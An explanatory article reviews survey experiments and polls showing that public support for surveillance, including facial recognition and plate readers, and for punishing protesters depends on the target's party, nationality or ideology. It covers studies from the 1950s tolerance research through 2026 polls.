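# How public support for AI surveillance depends on who is targeted

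## What it means for support to depend on the target

Public support for government surveillance depends in part on whom the government watches. In the United States, many people who approve of monitoring one political group object to the same monitoring of another, and their party often predicts which group they would spare. Researchers have studied versions of this pattern since the 1950s, at first by asking about the rights of Communists and atheists. The pattern may affect whether people still consent to surveillance after a change of government.

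In four surveys, Cora Caton and Kevin Mullinix, political scientists at the University of Kansas, asked Americans about restricting the liberties of suspected terrorists, for instance by monitoring their phones. They varied how the suspects were labeled. Republicans were less willing to restrict the liberties of suspects labeled white nationalists than of suspects with no label, and Democrats were more willing, according to the abstract that Lewis (2022) reprinted in *Base Politics*.

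AI surveillance uses software to identify, track or profile people. Facial recognition compares a face on camera with stored photographs. Automated licence plate readers photograph passing cars and log where and when each passed. Other systems follow the location of mobile phones, score people for their risk of offending, or combine records from separate agencies. Support for these tools varies considerably with how they are used. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 US study in which almost 70% of respondents supported tracking the phone of someone who appeared likely to commit a crime. Support fell below half for other uses, and opponents outnumbered supporters when the tracking took place at protests, public events or voting locations.

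The target of a measure is the person or group that the authorities use it on, and the controller is the government, party or agency that runs it. A target effect is the change in support when only the target's identity changes, and a controller effect is the change when only the controller changes. A target who belongs to the respondent's own party is a co-partisan, and one who belongs to the opposing party is an out-partisan. In Scientific American's *Political Affiliation Influences Our Fear of Data Collection*, researchers at the University of Maryland and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems reported what looks like a controller effect around the 2020 election. Under a Republican president, Republicans were 9 points more likely than Democrats to accept government data collection against terrorism. A year later, under a Democratic president, Democrats were 9 points more likely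 than Republicans to accept it.

### What a plain poll leaves open

Pollsters often list several groups and ask about each. When YouGov (2025) did this with 1,131 US citizens, 84% accepted government monitoring of the online activity of suspected terrorists and 66% accepted it for politicians. For political activists, 72% of Republicans accepted it, compared with less than half of Democrats.

The poll fits several explanations of that last gap equally well, and a double standard is only one of them. Republicans may mind online monitoring less in general. They may also have pictured left-wing activists, since the published wording does not specify what kind of activist, and Democrats may have pictured the same people. The answers may also reflect who controlled the surveillance. A Republican ran the government at the time, and 74% of Republicans approved of how Donald Trump was handling surveillance,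 compared with 10% of Democrats.

Comparing groups within one party is not much more informative. Suspected terrorists and politicians differ not only in their politics but also in how dangerous they seem and in what the law lets the government do to them. A respondent who rates a whole list of groups can also notice the comparison and give them more similar ratings.

### How survey experiments work

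Researchers use random assignment to test whether support depends on the target. In a vignette experiment, respondents read a short scenario, and a computer picks at random which version each of them gets. Half might read that the police plan to monitor the messages of a right-wing group before a march, while the other half read the same sentence with "left-wing" in it. Because assignment is random, the two halves are similar, within sampling error, in age, party, temperament and even traits that nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than that error, the changed word is the reason. Let A(p, t) be the share of party p that approves when the target is t. The target effect for party p is then A(p, right-wing) − A(p, left-wing). No respondent reads both versions, so the method gives an average for a group and can't show that any one person applies a double standard.

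For decades, survey researchers could use little more than two versions of a question, a design called the split ballot. Sniderman (2023), in *Political Realism*, credits CASES, a program Merrill Shanks created, with changing this. It turned the questionnaire into software that randomly varies wording and order during the interview.

*Mind the Gap*, a study of political violence, is a good example of the modern version of this kind of experiment. In January 2024, 2,030 Americans read about a rally where members of the opposing party caused a nonviolent disruption and people from the rally beat them up. The scenario's six versions varied the organisers (Republicans, Democrats or people of no stated party) and the disruption (shouting or physical obstruction). Respondents rated the beating on a seven-point scale from completely unjustified to completely justified. The beating is the same whichever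 party commits it, so if Democrats rate it as more justified when Democrats do it, they are reacting to party.

It is harder to hold everything else constant in surveillance vignettes. A reader may picture an armed militia when a vignette mentions a "right-wing group" and a student club when it mentions a "left-wing group," so the experimenter has changed the apparent danger along with the politics. A careful design states what the group has done. Without that information, a difference in support is still real, but researchers can't tell whether dislike or fear caused it.

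A conjoint experiment varies many features of a case at once. A respondent might see two surveillance programmes side by side and choose which one to allow. Each programme randomly combines a tool (facial recognition or plate readers), a target (a left-wing protest, a right-wing protest or a street with many burglaries), an agency (city police or the FBI) and a legal safeguard (a warrant or none). Each person judges only a few of the 24 possible programmes. Since the features vary independently, researchers can average over the others to estimate the effect of each one, such as how much more likely people are to accept a programme when it requires a warrant. They call this the average marginal component effect. It puts the target on the same scale as the other features, so a 10-point target effect looks modest if requiring a warrant raises support by 25 points. But it also averages over people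 who react in opposite directions, so a target effect can nearly disappear unless researchers estimate it separately for each party.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers ask equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans whether the police should monitor a political group, naming a right-wing or a left-wing one at random. The figures below are made up.

| Share who approve (invented) | Right-wing group | Left-wing group | Gap |
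|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Republicans | 35% | 65% | 30 points, the other way |
| Everyone | 47.5% | 52.5% | 5 points |

The bottom row averages the two above it: (60 + 35) ÷ 2 is 47.5, and (40 + 65) ÷ 2 is 52.5. Democrats have a double standard of 20 points and Republicans one of 30, but these mostly cancel in the average because they point in opposite directions. A journalist who saw only the bottom row would write that Americans are evenly split and that the target hardly matters. If the Republican figures had been 40% and 60%, the bottom row would have been 50% and 50%, hiding both double standards completely. With 500 people in each of the four cells, the 20-point gap among Democrats has a margin of error of about 6 points, while the 5-point gap in the bottom row has one of about 4 and is barely statistically significant.

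In the table, which party supports surveillance more also depends on the target. Support is 25 points higher among Democrats than Republicans when the target is the right-wing group, and 25 points higher among Republicans when it is the left-wing group. Averaged over both targets, support is exactly 50% in each party.

A question that names no group can mislead further. If the word "extremists" makes every Democrat think of the right-wing group and every Republican think of the left-wing one, approval would be (60 + 65) ÷ 2, or 62.5%. That is more than the measure would get against either group by name. Real respondents are less uniform, but they do picture different groups. In the University of Kansas's *Partisan viewpoints shape attitudes toward limiting civil liberties of suspected terrorists* (2022), Mullinix says that many Americans think first of Islamic extremism when they hear the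 word "terrorist", whereas Democrats think of white nationalism.

### Where the question comes from

Research on target effects grew out of the study of political tolerance, meaning the willingness to let people one opposes exercise their rights. In 1954, at the height of the McCarthy-era campaign against Communists, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer ran a large survey, published in 1955 as *Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties*. He asked whether a Communist, a socialist and an opponent of religion should each be free to speak in public, teach at a college and have a book in the local library (Smith 2009, *A Review of the Stouffer Civil Liberties Items*). Support for civil liberties was high in principle but, in Sniderman's account, disappeared in actual controversies. Community leaders held to the principle better. The Harvard Crimson reported that about twice as many of them as of the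 general public would let someone speak against religion, with a similar ratio for an admitted Communist.

In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) compared support for democratic principles with support for applying them, among registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7% and 98.0% agreed with general statements, such as that the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions. On ten statements that applied those principles to particular cases, agreement never reached 90%. Some of the ten resemble a modern target comparison because they use nearly identical wording for a Black politician and a Communist. They concern whether the town should stop that person from running for mayor, or from taking office after a legal election. Majorities in both cities would have stopped the Communist at either point, but neither city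 had a majority for stopping the Black politician. Prothro and Grigg inferred that people who denied Communists free speech were reacting to Communists rather than to free speech.

They also found a reason to be cautious about all such answers. In Tallahassee, 42.0% said that a Black person should not run for mayor, but a Black candidate had campaigned for that office a few months earlier, and white residents had not tried to obstruct him.

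The General Social Survey, a national survey, began repeating Stouffer's questions in 1972, and the answers grew steadily more tolerant. In 1979 Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus argued in *An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance* that this progress was illusory. The questions asked about groups that researchers had chosen, most of them on the left, and by the 1970s fewer Americans felt threatened by those groups. People who no longer objected to Communists were not showing tolerance when they said a Communist should be allowed to speak.

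Their remedy was the least-liked-group method, in which respondents pick the group they like least from a list that covers left and right. The interviewer then asks what that group should be allowed to do, such as hold public rallies or teach in public schools. Sniderman notes that one of the standard questions is whether the government should tap the group's phones, so this research has long covered surveillance. By this measure, tolerance had hardly changed since the 1950s. Liberals mostly chose groups on the right and conservatives mostly chose groups on the left, and neither side was fully tolerant of the groups it chose. Sullivan and his co-authors called this pattern pluralistic intolerance and found some comfort in it, because scattered dislikes make it harder for a majority to form against any one group. The bottom row of the invented table has the same pattern.

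The political scientist James Gibson reported in *Pluralistic Intolerance in America* (1986) that people who support repression of left-wing groups also support it against right-wing ones. Some people are therefore more willing to repress any group, and the effect of the target adds to that general willingness. Dislikes are also not always spread across the political spectrum. Mutz (2024), in *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era*, used the least-liked method on a US panel between 2020 and 2022 and found that people overwhelmingly wanted to curb the free speech of right-leaning groups. Mutz also relays a criticism of the lists of groups shown to respondents. One study listed the Black Panthers and the Symbionese Liberation Army, both of which had recently engaged in violence, so a respondent who defended their rights could seem to be condoning it.

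The method is also limited for studying target effects because it measures how people treat a group they dislike but not how they would treat one they like. Democrats and Republicans also end up judging different groups. Researchers can make the missing comparison by randomly assigning which group each person judges.

### How closely the evidence bears on AI

Few studies vary the target of an AI tool, so much of what researchers know comes from related subjects. The most direct evidence comes from questions about AI surveillance itself, which name facial recognition, plate readers or linked databases. Less direct evidence concerns older surveillance, such as phone tapping, the monitoring of online activity and government data collection, and includes Caton and Mullinix's experiments and the YouGov poll. The least direct evidence concerns policing and punishment, where respondents judge arrests,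 crowd control or sentences for co-partisans and out-partisans. It can show that party affects people's views of state force, but someone who wants a rioter from the other side to serve a longer sentence may not want that side's phones tracked.

Findings on older surveillance also apply only partly to AI surveillance. Police usually tap the phone of someone they already suspect, whereas a plate reader logs every passing car and police decide afterwards whom to look for. People who imagine a phone tap being used on a stranger may imagine a plate reader recording their own car. That could make their support depend less on the target, or change nothing if they trust the police to search only for the other side.

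## Experiments that change who is watched

In several experiments, researchers kept a security power the same and changed only the named target. The experiments covered older powers, such as phone tapping, the monitoring of messages and bank records, and indefinite detention, but not AI surveillance. They were also about terrorism, so their results may not carry over to ordinary crime or protest.

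### White nationalists and Islamic fundamentalists

Caton and Mullinix's experiments are the clearest American example of a target effect that splits the parties. Each respondent read a randomly chosen version of a question that described terrorism suspects as white nationalists, as Islamic fundamentalists or with no label. Three of the four surveys used national samples taken at different times, and the fourth sampled US military service members. Respondents said whether they would support restricting the suspects' liberties, for example by banning them from speaking in public, monitoring their phones or holding them indefinitely. A chart in the University of Kansas account combines the answers into one index of general willingness to restrict liberties, so it doesn't show support for phone monitoring separately.

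The effect of the white nationalist label is the difference in the index between the version with the label and the version without it. Caton and Mullinix found that this effect depended on party. Relative to how they treated unlabelled suspects, Republicans were far less likely than Democrats to restrict the liberties of white nationalists.

The baseline isn't neutral, however, because people picture different suspects when the question names none. If most Republicans picture an Islamic extremist, the effect of the white nationalist label among them reflects how differently they respond to that imagined extremist and a white nationalist. Democrats who already had white nationalists in mind learn less from the label, so the experiment may understate how differently they would treat the two kinds of suspect. According to the University of Kansas, party changed the effect of the Islamic fundamentalist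 label inconsistently from one survey to the next. The same problem may explain this, because respondents who were already thinking of Islamic extremism learn almost nothing new from that label.

Caton and Mullinix found that partisan differences in the effect of the white nationalist label were largest after January 6, 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. Mullinix takes this to mean that a label's effect depends on what is happening when people hear it.

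The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the label effect, because researchers randomly assigned the label people read, but not whether they answered before or after the riot. A wider gap also has several possible causes: Democrats may have become harsher towards white nationalists, Republicans may have become more protective of them, or either party may have changed its idea of an unlabelled terrorist.

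Caton and Mullinix take no position on which kind of terrorism is the bigger threat. Their results don't prove that anyone is being unfair, because someone who believes white nationalists are more dangerous than other suspects has a reason to want white nationalists' phones monitored.

### Foreigners, minorities and dangerous groups

Other changes of target affect both parties in much the same way. *Whose Rights?*, by the sociologists Brooks and Manza, reports experiments from national telephone surveys of Americans in 2007, 2009 and 2010. The last two surveys had 1,542 and 1,216 completed interviews. Respondents heard about the same measure with a different target, usually a foreign national or an American citizen. Scores run from 0 (strongest opposition) to 1 (strongest support), so a score of 0.60 is an average position on that scale, not the percentage of people who approve.

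| Measure | Original target | New target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military prisons and courts for terrorism suspects | Foreign nationals: 0.79 | American citizens: 0.60 | −0.19 |
| The same | American citizens: 0.60 | American citizens of Middle Eastern background: 0.64 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Monitoring phone, banking and email records | Americans: 0.16 | Middle Eastern background: 0.32 | +0.16 |
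| All steps to prevent terrorism, even if they violate rights | Foreign nationals: 0.57 | Americans: 0.50 | −0.07 |
| The same, after a reminder of recent plots | Foreign nationals: 0.66 | Americans: 0.57 | −0.09 |
| Torture, 2009 | A suspect: 0.37 | A suspect who is American: 0.32 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Torture, 2010 | An American citizen: 0.37 | An American citizen of Middle Eastern background: 0.34 | −0.03 (not significant) |

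The largest effect was that of citizenship on support for military courts. Ethnic background had no significant effect on that support on average, but its effect varied with education. Brooks and Manza estimate that a Middle Eastern background raised support by 0.07 among people with the average level of schooling, about 14.5 years, and lowered it by 0.09 among those with 20 years.

Mentioning the targets' ethnic background doubled the score on the monitoring question, although the higher score still showed clear opposition. People who already felt threatened by terrorism reacted most. Another version of the question mentioned an existing 2008 law that authorised such surveillance. This raised the score to 0.38, a slightly larger effect than changing the target had.

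On the rights question, the evidence for a nationality effect is less firm than the difference between averages in the table suggests. Brooks and Manza first found that nationality and the reminder of terrorist plots had separate and similar effects. When they fitted a model that allowed for differences in education, the effect of nationality was 0.08 among respondents who had heard the reminder and zero among those who hadn't.

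Torture was the exception, because support for it barely changed with the suspect's identity, and reminding people of recent plots didn't change it either. Americans opposed torture on average, apparently for reasons that didn't depend on who the suspect was.

Brooks and Manza found no significant difference, in any of their experiments, between how Democrats and Republicans reacted to these changes of target. Republicans were more supportive of the counterterrorism measures overall, but changing the target from a foreigner to a citizen shifted support about equally in both parties. The white nationalist label, by contrast, affected the two parties very differently. One plausible reason is that neither party in 2007–2010 saw foreign nationals as its own people, whereas many respondents may connect white nationalism with one side of politics. The surveys also predate much of the recent growth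 in partisan hostility. Six of the questions were asked both before and after Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush as president, and average support changed significantly on only one, about security checks at airports.

Many of these results could come from dislike of outsiders, or from fear of terrorism if respondents assume that foreigners are more likely to be terrorists. In *Counterterrorism Policies and Attitudes Towards Out-Groups*, Christensen and Aars (2019) tried to separate these explanations in Norway by varying the group named in a question about wiretapping. They tested whether Norwegians would treat Muslims in general like radical Muslims. If fear of terrorism had turned into distrust of all Muslims, respondents should have accepted more wiretapping of both groups.

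The group named in the question strongly influenced the answers, but Christensen and Aars rejected the idea of a general backlash against Muslims. Norwegians were willing to give the police more freedom against both radical Muslims and extreme right-wing groups, which the police had identified as the greatest security risks. Christensen and Aars conclude that citizens can distinguish groups that want to undermine democracy from those that are merely different from themselves.

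Support for surveillance rose when it targeted either of two groups with opposed ideologies, both of which had a reputation for danger. This target effect is easier to defend than a partisan double standard. But people may be relying on the police to tell them who is dangerous, in which case their support is only as sound as the police assessment.

Separating radicals from everyone else doesn't always protect the rest of a group. *The Paradox of the Moderate Muslim Discourse* argues that treating "moderate" Muslims as a special category promotes support for anti-Muslim policies. Its first study, in early 2017, surveyed 148 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and measured whether people who drew this distinction also supported such policies. The study was small and didn't randomly assign a target, so it doesn't overturn the Norwegian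 result, but it suggests a reason to check what people mean when they say they only want the radicals watched.

### When the attack stays the same

A German experiment came closer to holding the danger constant. For *Security vs. civil liberties* (2023), a researcher at the University of Mannheim surveyed 2,045 people in June 2022, matching the sample to the German population by age, gender and education. Respondents imagined that an explosion in a terrorist attack had injured several people and that politicians then proposed monitoring phone calls, letters, emails, social media accounts and chats. They rated their support for the proposal on a ten-point scale.

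The scenario varied in four ways:

- The attackers were Islamist, right-wing or climate-radical, or the text didn't specify their motive.
- The attack was a serious danger to people like the respondent, or it wasn't, or the text didn't mention this.
- The politicians came from the Greens or from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), or the text named no party.
- The surveillance covered every citizen or only suspicious individuals and groups, or the text left its scope open.

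These options combine into 108 scenarios (4 × 3 × 3 × 3), and each respondent read one. That left only about 19 people per scenario, so the researcher estimated the effect of each feature separately, as in a conjoint experiment.

The attackers' ideology made no detectable difference to support for surveillance. AfD sympathisers were no less supportive after a right-wing attack, and Green sympathisers were no less supportive after a climate-radical one, although the researcher had expected people to be more lenient when they shared a milder form of the attackers' beliefs. Further checks of people with extreme views or a high propensity to violence found no leniency either.

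This is good evidence that most people don't excuse a bombing because of its cause, but it is weaker evidence that support for surveillance doesn't depend on its target. The sample had about 240 AfD sympathisers, or roughly 60 for each of the four descriptions of the attackers. A comparison of two descriptions within this group therefore has a margin of error of about one point on the ten-point scale, which could hide a moderate double standard. The scenario also named the attackers' ideology, but the surveillance applied to every citizen or to unspecified suspects, so respondents never had to say whether the police should monitor right-wing or environmental groups.

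Scope mattered much more. Compared with a proposal of unspecified scope, support was 0.57 points lower when the surveillance covered every citizen and 0.66 points higher when it covered only suspects, a difference of 1.23 points between the two. People evidently care whether they are among the targets. Of the findings from these experiments, this one comes closest to AI surveillance, because networks of plate readers and facial recognition systems collect data on everyone who passes.

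Only people who had read that the attack endangered them clearly preferred narrow surveillance. Those who had read that it didn't gave similar ratings to both kinds. The danger text had no overall effect, and the researcher found that it hadn't made people feel more threatened. The experiment therefore can't settle how much personal fear matters.

The party behind the proposal clearly affected German respondents' support, while the attackers' ideology had no visible effect. Compared with a proposal from unnamed politicians, support was 0.49 points lower when the Greens proposed the surveillance and 0.91 points lower when the AfD did. Dislike of the party explained most of the drop. When the AfD made the proposal, support among people who disliked the party was roughly two points lower than among everyone else, while sympathisers were no more supportive than neutral respondents. For the Greens,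 the gap between people who disliked the party and everyone else was 1.3 points. Since 72% of the sample disliked the AfD and 41% disliked the Greens, naming either party was bound to lower average support.

### What a poll about twelve groups adds

Few experiments have tested the targets now most disputed in the United States, such as activists and foreign students, so a poll is the next best source. YouGov's *Privacy and Govt. Surveillance* (2025) asked US citizens between May 30 and June 3 whether it was acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of twelve groups. The table shows the share who found it acceptable, by party.

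| Group | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International students | 33% | 46% | 78% | 45 points |
| Political activists | 29% | 37% | 72% | 43 |
| Illegal immigrants | 46% | 60% | 89% | 43 |
| Citizens of allied countries | 26% | 35% | 59% | 33 |
| Journalists | 24% | 28% | 56% | 32 |
| Government workers | 43% | 56% | 72% | 29 |
| Legal immigrants | 24% | 29% | 51% | 27 |
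| Citizens of hostile countries | 59% | 65% | 83% | 24 |
| US citizens | 23% | 22% | 42% | 19 |
| Children | 25% | 27% | 44% | 19 |
| Politicians | 57% | 67% | 74% | 17 |
| Suspected terrorists | 80% | 80% | 92% | 12 |

Democrats and Republicans nearly agree about surveillance of suspected terrorists but are far apart on students, activists and journalists. The figures come from about 370 Democrats and 300 Republicans, so each party gap in the table has a margin of error of up to about 9 points. Even so, the gap for activists is clearly larger than the gap for suspected terrorists.

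Republicans were more accepting than Democrats of monitoring every one of the twelve groups, so part of each gap probably reflects a general difference in how the parties saw government monitoring at the time. The 19-point gap for US citizens gives a rough idea of the size of that difference. Subtracting it leaves 26 points for students, 24 for activists and 13 for journalists. The remainder for suspected terrorists is negative, but 80% of Democrats favoured monitoring them, so the gap couldn't have exceeded 20 points.

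This subtraction cannot replace an experiment, because YouGov asked everyone about the same groups instead of assigning targets at random. The gaps may therefore still reflect distrust of the government in power at the time as well as views of the target. In the same poll, 55% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans were very concerned that the government could use surveillance against political opponents or to suppress dissent.

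Brooks and Manza's surveys show how much comparing separate questions can mislead. In 2009 the average score was 0.76 for monitoring phone calls between Americans and suspected terrorists abroad, and 0.16 for monitoring Americans' phone, banking and email records. The questions also differed in wording and in the kinds of data collected, so the 0.60 difference may not come entirely from the mention of terrorists. In the experiment, which randomly assigned the target each respondent heard, replacing Americans with people of Middle Eastern background changed the score by 0.16.

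The poll's strength is that it covers a dozen targets in a recent political setting and shows which of them would be most useful to test in an experiment.

### How large the effects are

The German and American results can be compared by dividing differences on the German 1-to-10 scale by nine, which gives fractions of the full range, the form Brooks and Manza's scores already take. Changing who was watched from all citizens to suspects only moved German support by 0.14 of the range, and naming the AfD as the proposer moved it by 0.10. In the American experiments, changing the target's nationality or ethnic background moved support by 0.07 to 0.19 where the effect on the simple averages was significant. For the white nationalist label and the Norwegian wiretaps, only verbal descriptions are available. Mullinix calls the partisan differences "pretty substantial", and Christensen and Aars write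 that the named group strongly influenced attitudes.

Most of these effects are about a tenth to a fifth of the scale, which is large enough to matter when opinion is closely divided. But in Brooks and Manza's surveys, none of them moved average support across the midpoint. On average, respondents still supported military courts when the targets were American citizens, and still opposed monitoring when the targets were people of Middle Eastern background.

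Reminders of danger had effects of a similar size. In Brooks and Manza's surveys, mentioning recent terrorist plots raised support for violating rights by 0.07 to 0.09. Support for extra airport checks on people who had travelled to the Middle East was 0.67 without a reminder, 0.77 after a mention of a real attempted bombing, and 0.81 after a mention of a hypothetical attack.

Party matters least where people of all politics already think the target is dangerous. American partisans nearly agree about suspected terrorists, Norwegians would give the police more freedom against extremists of opposite kinds, and Germans responded to a bombing in the same way whatever its motive. But perceived danger can affect the parties unequally. In a US experiment reported in *Bridging Partisan Divisions over Antiterrorism Policies*, lowering people's estimates of the chance of another attack substantially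 reduced support for antiterrorism policies, mainly among Democrats who had thought an attack likely.

Party affects support for surveillance most when people can disagree about how dangerous the targets are. Republicans and Democrats may disagree about how much of a threat white nationalists are, and YouGov's question gave no reason to think that activists, journalists or students were a threat.

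## Double standards in policing protest and punishing offenders

The authorities use surveillance to find out who someone is and where they were. Later decisions follow from that information, such as whether the police break up a crowd, whether a prosecutor brings charges and how long a court sends someone to prison. If people want those decisions to be harsher on their opponents, it matters whose faces and licence plates the state records. None of the experiments on these later decisions tests an AI tool.

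### The same harm at two kinds of protest

Silver and Shi, in *Punishing Protesters on the “Other Side”* (2023), had 1,229 Americans read about a protester who caused harm at either a pro-Trump rally or a Black Lives Matter protest. In one scenario, the protester throws a rock that injures a bystander or a police officer. In the other, the protester attends while infected with COVID-19, knowingly or not, and a first responder catches the disease and dies.

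Respondents then said how much they supported three responses. The first was police repression, meaning a more forceful presence, such as officers in riot gear or soldiers controlling the crowd. The second was legal repression, such as a law banning the group's future protests. The third was punishing the individual protester.

Silver and Shi found that liberals and conservatives both wanted harsher treatment for the other side's protesters than for their own, although both groups had caused the same harm. The bias appeared in support for police repression and punishment, and to a lesser extent in support for legal repression. The bias in punishment was larger when a rock hit a police officer.

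According to the University of Rhode Island's *Americans favor punishing only protestors they disagree with, new research shows* (2023), conservatives wanted strong criminal punishment for the other side's protesters but tended not to favour banning protests, whereas strong liberals strongly supported bans. A ban applies to protests that haven't happened yet, so support for it depends on what people expect the movement to do next. Liberals may have expected worse from pro-Trump crowds than conservatives did from Black Lives Matter, so the difference doesn't show that liberals are more repressive in general.

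Silver and Shi also noticed that respondents supported measures the law doesn't allow. Banning a movement's protests would probably violate the First Amendment, and going to a protest while ill isn't a crime. Majority support for a measure therefore doesn't show that it is lawful, and people can want an unlawful measure applied to one side in particular.

A pro-Trump rally and a Black Lives Matter protest differ in more than party, because Black Lives Matter campaigns about race and the police, and respondents' views on either could affect their answers. Christi Metcalfe and Justin Pickett tried to separate some of these influences in an October 2020 experiment, described in PsyPost's *New research sheds light on attitudes towards police repression of protests* (2022). They gave each of 1,000 American adults one of 256 versions of a story about a protest. The versions varied the protest's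 size, duration, effect on traffic, level of violence, cause and whether weapons were present. The cause was pro-immigrant, pro-Black Lives Matter, pro-Confederacy or against social distancing.

The public generally opposed repressive policing of protests. Some of the protesters' tactics raised support for it by making respondents more afraid, and the protesters' goals also affected support. The effects of tactics and goals are harder to separate at real protests because the police response also varies. According to *How Police Behavior Shapes Perceptions of Protests* (2025), police reactions to Black Lives Matter protests varied widely even when the protests had similar messages and tactics.

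Protesters' gender and family roles matter as well as their politics. Political Science Now's *The Motherhood Advantage and Feminist Immorality* describes research in which people were less willing to tolerate repression of protests led by women, especially wives and mothers, than of protests led by men or by feminist women. The difference remained when respondents thought the feminists' or men's protests were just as peaceful as the mothers'.

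### What polls about protest restrictions add

In December 2025 the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 US adults whether it was acceptable for the government to restrict a movement's protests to maintain public order. It asked separately about Black Lives Matter and MAGA groups, which support Donald Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement. For Black Lives Matter, 33% called the restrictions acceptable and 49% unacceptable (*Restricting BLM protests is unacceptable to half of Americans*). For MAGA groups, the figures were 36% and 40% (*Restricting MAGA protests is unacceptable to four-in-ten Americans*).

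Approval of restrictions barely differed between the movements. Opposition was 9 points lower for restrictions on MAGA groups, mostly because more people said these would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable. But supporters of the two parties could have opposite double standards that cancel out in these totals. Another caveat is that the same people answered both questions.

Verasight's *MPSA 2026 Omnibus Survey* (2026), which asked the public questions from political scientists in May 2026, repeated the Black Lives Matter question without a MAGA version. The result was almost the same, with 33% calling restrictions acceptable and 47% unacceptable. This suggests that opinion about the movement was stable over five months, but the survey can't show whether opinion depends on the target because it didn't ask the same question about MAGA.

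### Sentences and pardons

Druckman, Jin and colleagues, in *Unequal Punishment?* (2025), studied what people want to happen to someone after a conviction. They first asked respondents how important it is that the law treats everyone equally and privileges no one. The average answer in their first experiment was 89.5 out of 100 (92.2 among Democrats and 85.3 among Republicans). In Verasight's May 2026 survey, 84% agreed that the government should apply the law equally to everyone, including people from other parties.

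The first experiment, in December 2024, had 2,640 white respondents who identified with or leaned towards a party. Each read about six political crimes of increasing severity: protesting without a permit, vandalism, throwing rocks at people, arson, assault with a deadly weapon, and murder. In one version of the first case, Christopher Schmidt, a white restaurant owner, leads a protest against Republicans on the grounds of a county courthouse without a permit and refuses to leave when the police ask. Other respondents read about a protest against Democrats, or simply "a political protest", and the offender could be white, Black or of no stated race. Party and race stayed the same across all six cases for each respondent.

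Respondents chose a sentence from 11 options, from community service to more than 20 years in prison, and rated their support for a governor's pardon from 0 to 100. The sentencing options aren't evenly spaced (the second is one to three days in jail and the third is four to thirty days), so a difference of half a step can't be converted into months.

Respondents sentenced an offender from the other party about 0.55 of a step more harshly than one whose party the story didn't state. The predictions for white Democrats judging a vandal give a sense of the scale:

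| Offender | Sentence (1 to 11) | Support for a pardon (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| White Democrat | 2.10 | 33.1 |
| White Republican | 2.61 | 26.6 |
| Black Democrat | 1.65 | 43.8 |

Changing the vandal's party moved the sentence by half a step, from a few days in jail towards a few weeks, and changed support for a pardon by 6.5 points. Changing his race had a similar effect on the sentence and a larger one on support for a pardon. These shifts are modest, but any shift violates the principle that respondents had just rated so highly.

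Most of the partisan effect came from harshness towards opponents, with less evidence of leniency towards allies. Democrats did give co-partisans shorter sentences than offenders with no stated party. Republicans gave co-partisans longer sentences than offenders with no stated party, but gave Democrats even longer ones.

The second experiment, in April and May 2025, had 1,337 white and 1,120 Black respondents and dropped the versions with no stated party or race. The partisan bias appeared again. Across both experiments, Druckman and colleagues ran 12 tests for it by respondents' race and party, and 9 were statistically significant. The three exceptions were all among Republicans, including two among the 164 Black Republicans, a group too small for a precise estimate.

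The remaining exception was white Republicans' support for pardons, which didn't depend significantly on the offender's party in 2024 but did in 2025. Between the two surveys, Trump pardoned most of the people convicted over the Capitol riot, which may have made pardoning one's own side seem more normal. But the change may have nothing to do with politics, because the second experiment used a different panel of respondents and had fewer versions, which made real differences easier to detect.

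An offender's race had a different effect from his party. Black respondents were more lenient towards Black offenders, and their predicted support for pardoning a co-partisan was 39 if he was white and 60 if he was Black. White Democrats were also more lenient towards Black offenders. White Republicans showed no racial preference on average, but their reactions were split. Druckman and colleagues scored white respondents' racial attitudes from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more liberal views. Low scorers favoured white offenders and high scorers favoured Black ones. At 0.47, the average score among white Republicans, preferred sentences for Black and white offenders were about equal. White Democrats averaged 0.77.

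Druckman and colleagues suggest that white Democrats may be lenient because they think the justice system already discriminates against Black people and that a lighter sentence corrects for unfairness elsewhere in the system. People might similarly defend a partisan double standard by saying that the other side controls the police or the courts. The experiments can't distinguish sincere beliefs of this kind from favouritism.

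A further experiment tested whether voters would punish a leader who misused a legal power. Respondents read about a governor running for re-election, and some read that the governor had pardoned a convicted political murderer. Almost everyone opposed such a pardon. It lowered average voting support for a governor of the respondent's own party from 84 to 64 on a 100-point scale in the first survey, and by 16 points in the second. But support never fell below 50, so on average respondents still preferred their own party's governor to the challenger.

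### When the act outweighs the party

The strongest evidence that party matters less than it may seem comes from *When Push Comes to Shove* (Phillips, Munis and colleagues, 2025), which reports two conjoint experiments about a protest that turns violent in the respondent's state capital. In one, 3,402 people each saw five arrested people, one at a time, and chose a sentence for each, assuming a guilty verdict. In the other, 3,065 people each saw seven pairs of offenders and had to let one of each pair go free.

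The profiles described what the person had done and gave details such as age, occupation, race, gender and registered party. The target could be a counter-protester, a police officer, a small business or a government building, and the acts against each had three levels of severity. Someone might threaten an officer, punch one or severely injure one with a weapon. Acts against a building ranged from graffiti to burning it down.

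Severity had by far the largest effect. Respondents jailed 55% of people who had committed the mildest acts. The chance of jail was 25 percentage points higher for moderate acts and 37 points higher for the most serious. Average sentences were slightly under 1 year for the mildest acts, 1.4 years for moderate acts and 4.1 years for the most serious. Sentences were almost a year longer for attacking the police than for attacking a counter-protester or a small business.

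Out-partisans were about 2.4 percentage points more likely than co-partisans to go to jail, and their sentences were about four months longer. Phillips told PsyPost that injuring an officer with a deadly weapon, rather than threatening one, added four years to a sentence, while belonging to the opposing party added four months. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about which acts were worst, but Republicans were harsher on a few, adding about eight months for punching an officer or burning down a small business.

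Four months is still a large difference for party registration to make, about a sixth of the average sentence of 2.1 years. The double standard was also clearer in the experiment with pairs, where respondents had to choose which offender to free and were 6 points more likely to choose a co-partisan than an out-partisan. Choosing between two offenders requires a preference, whereas someone who sentences them separately can be severe with both.

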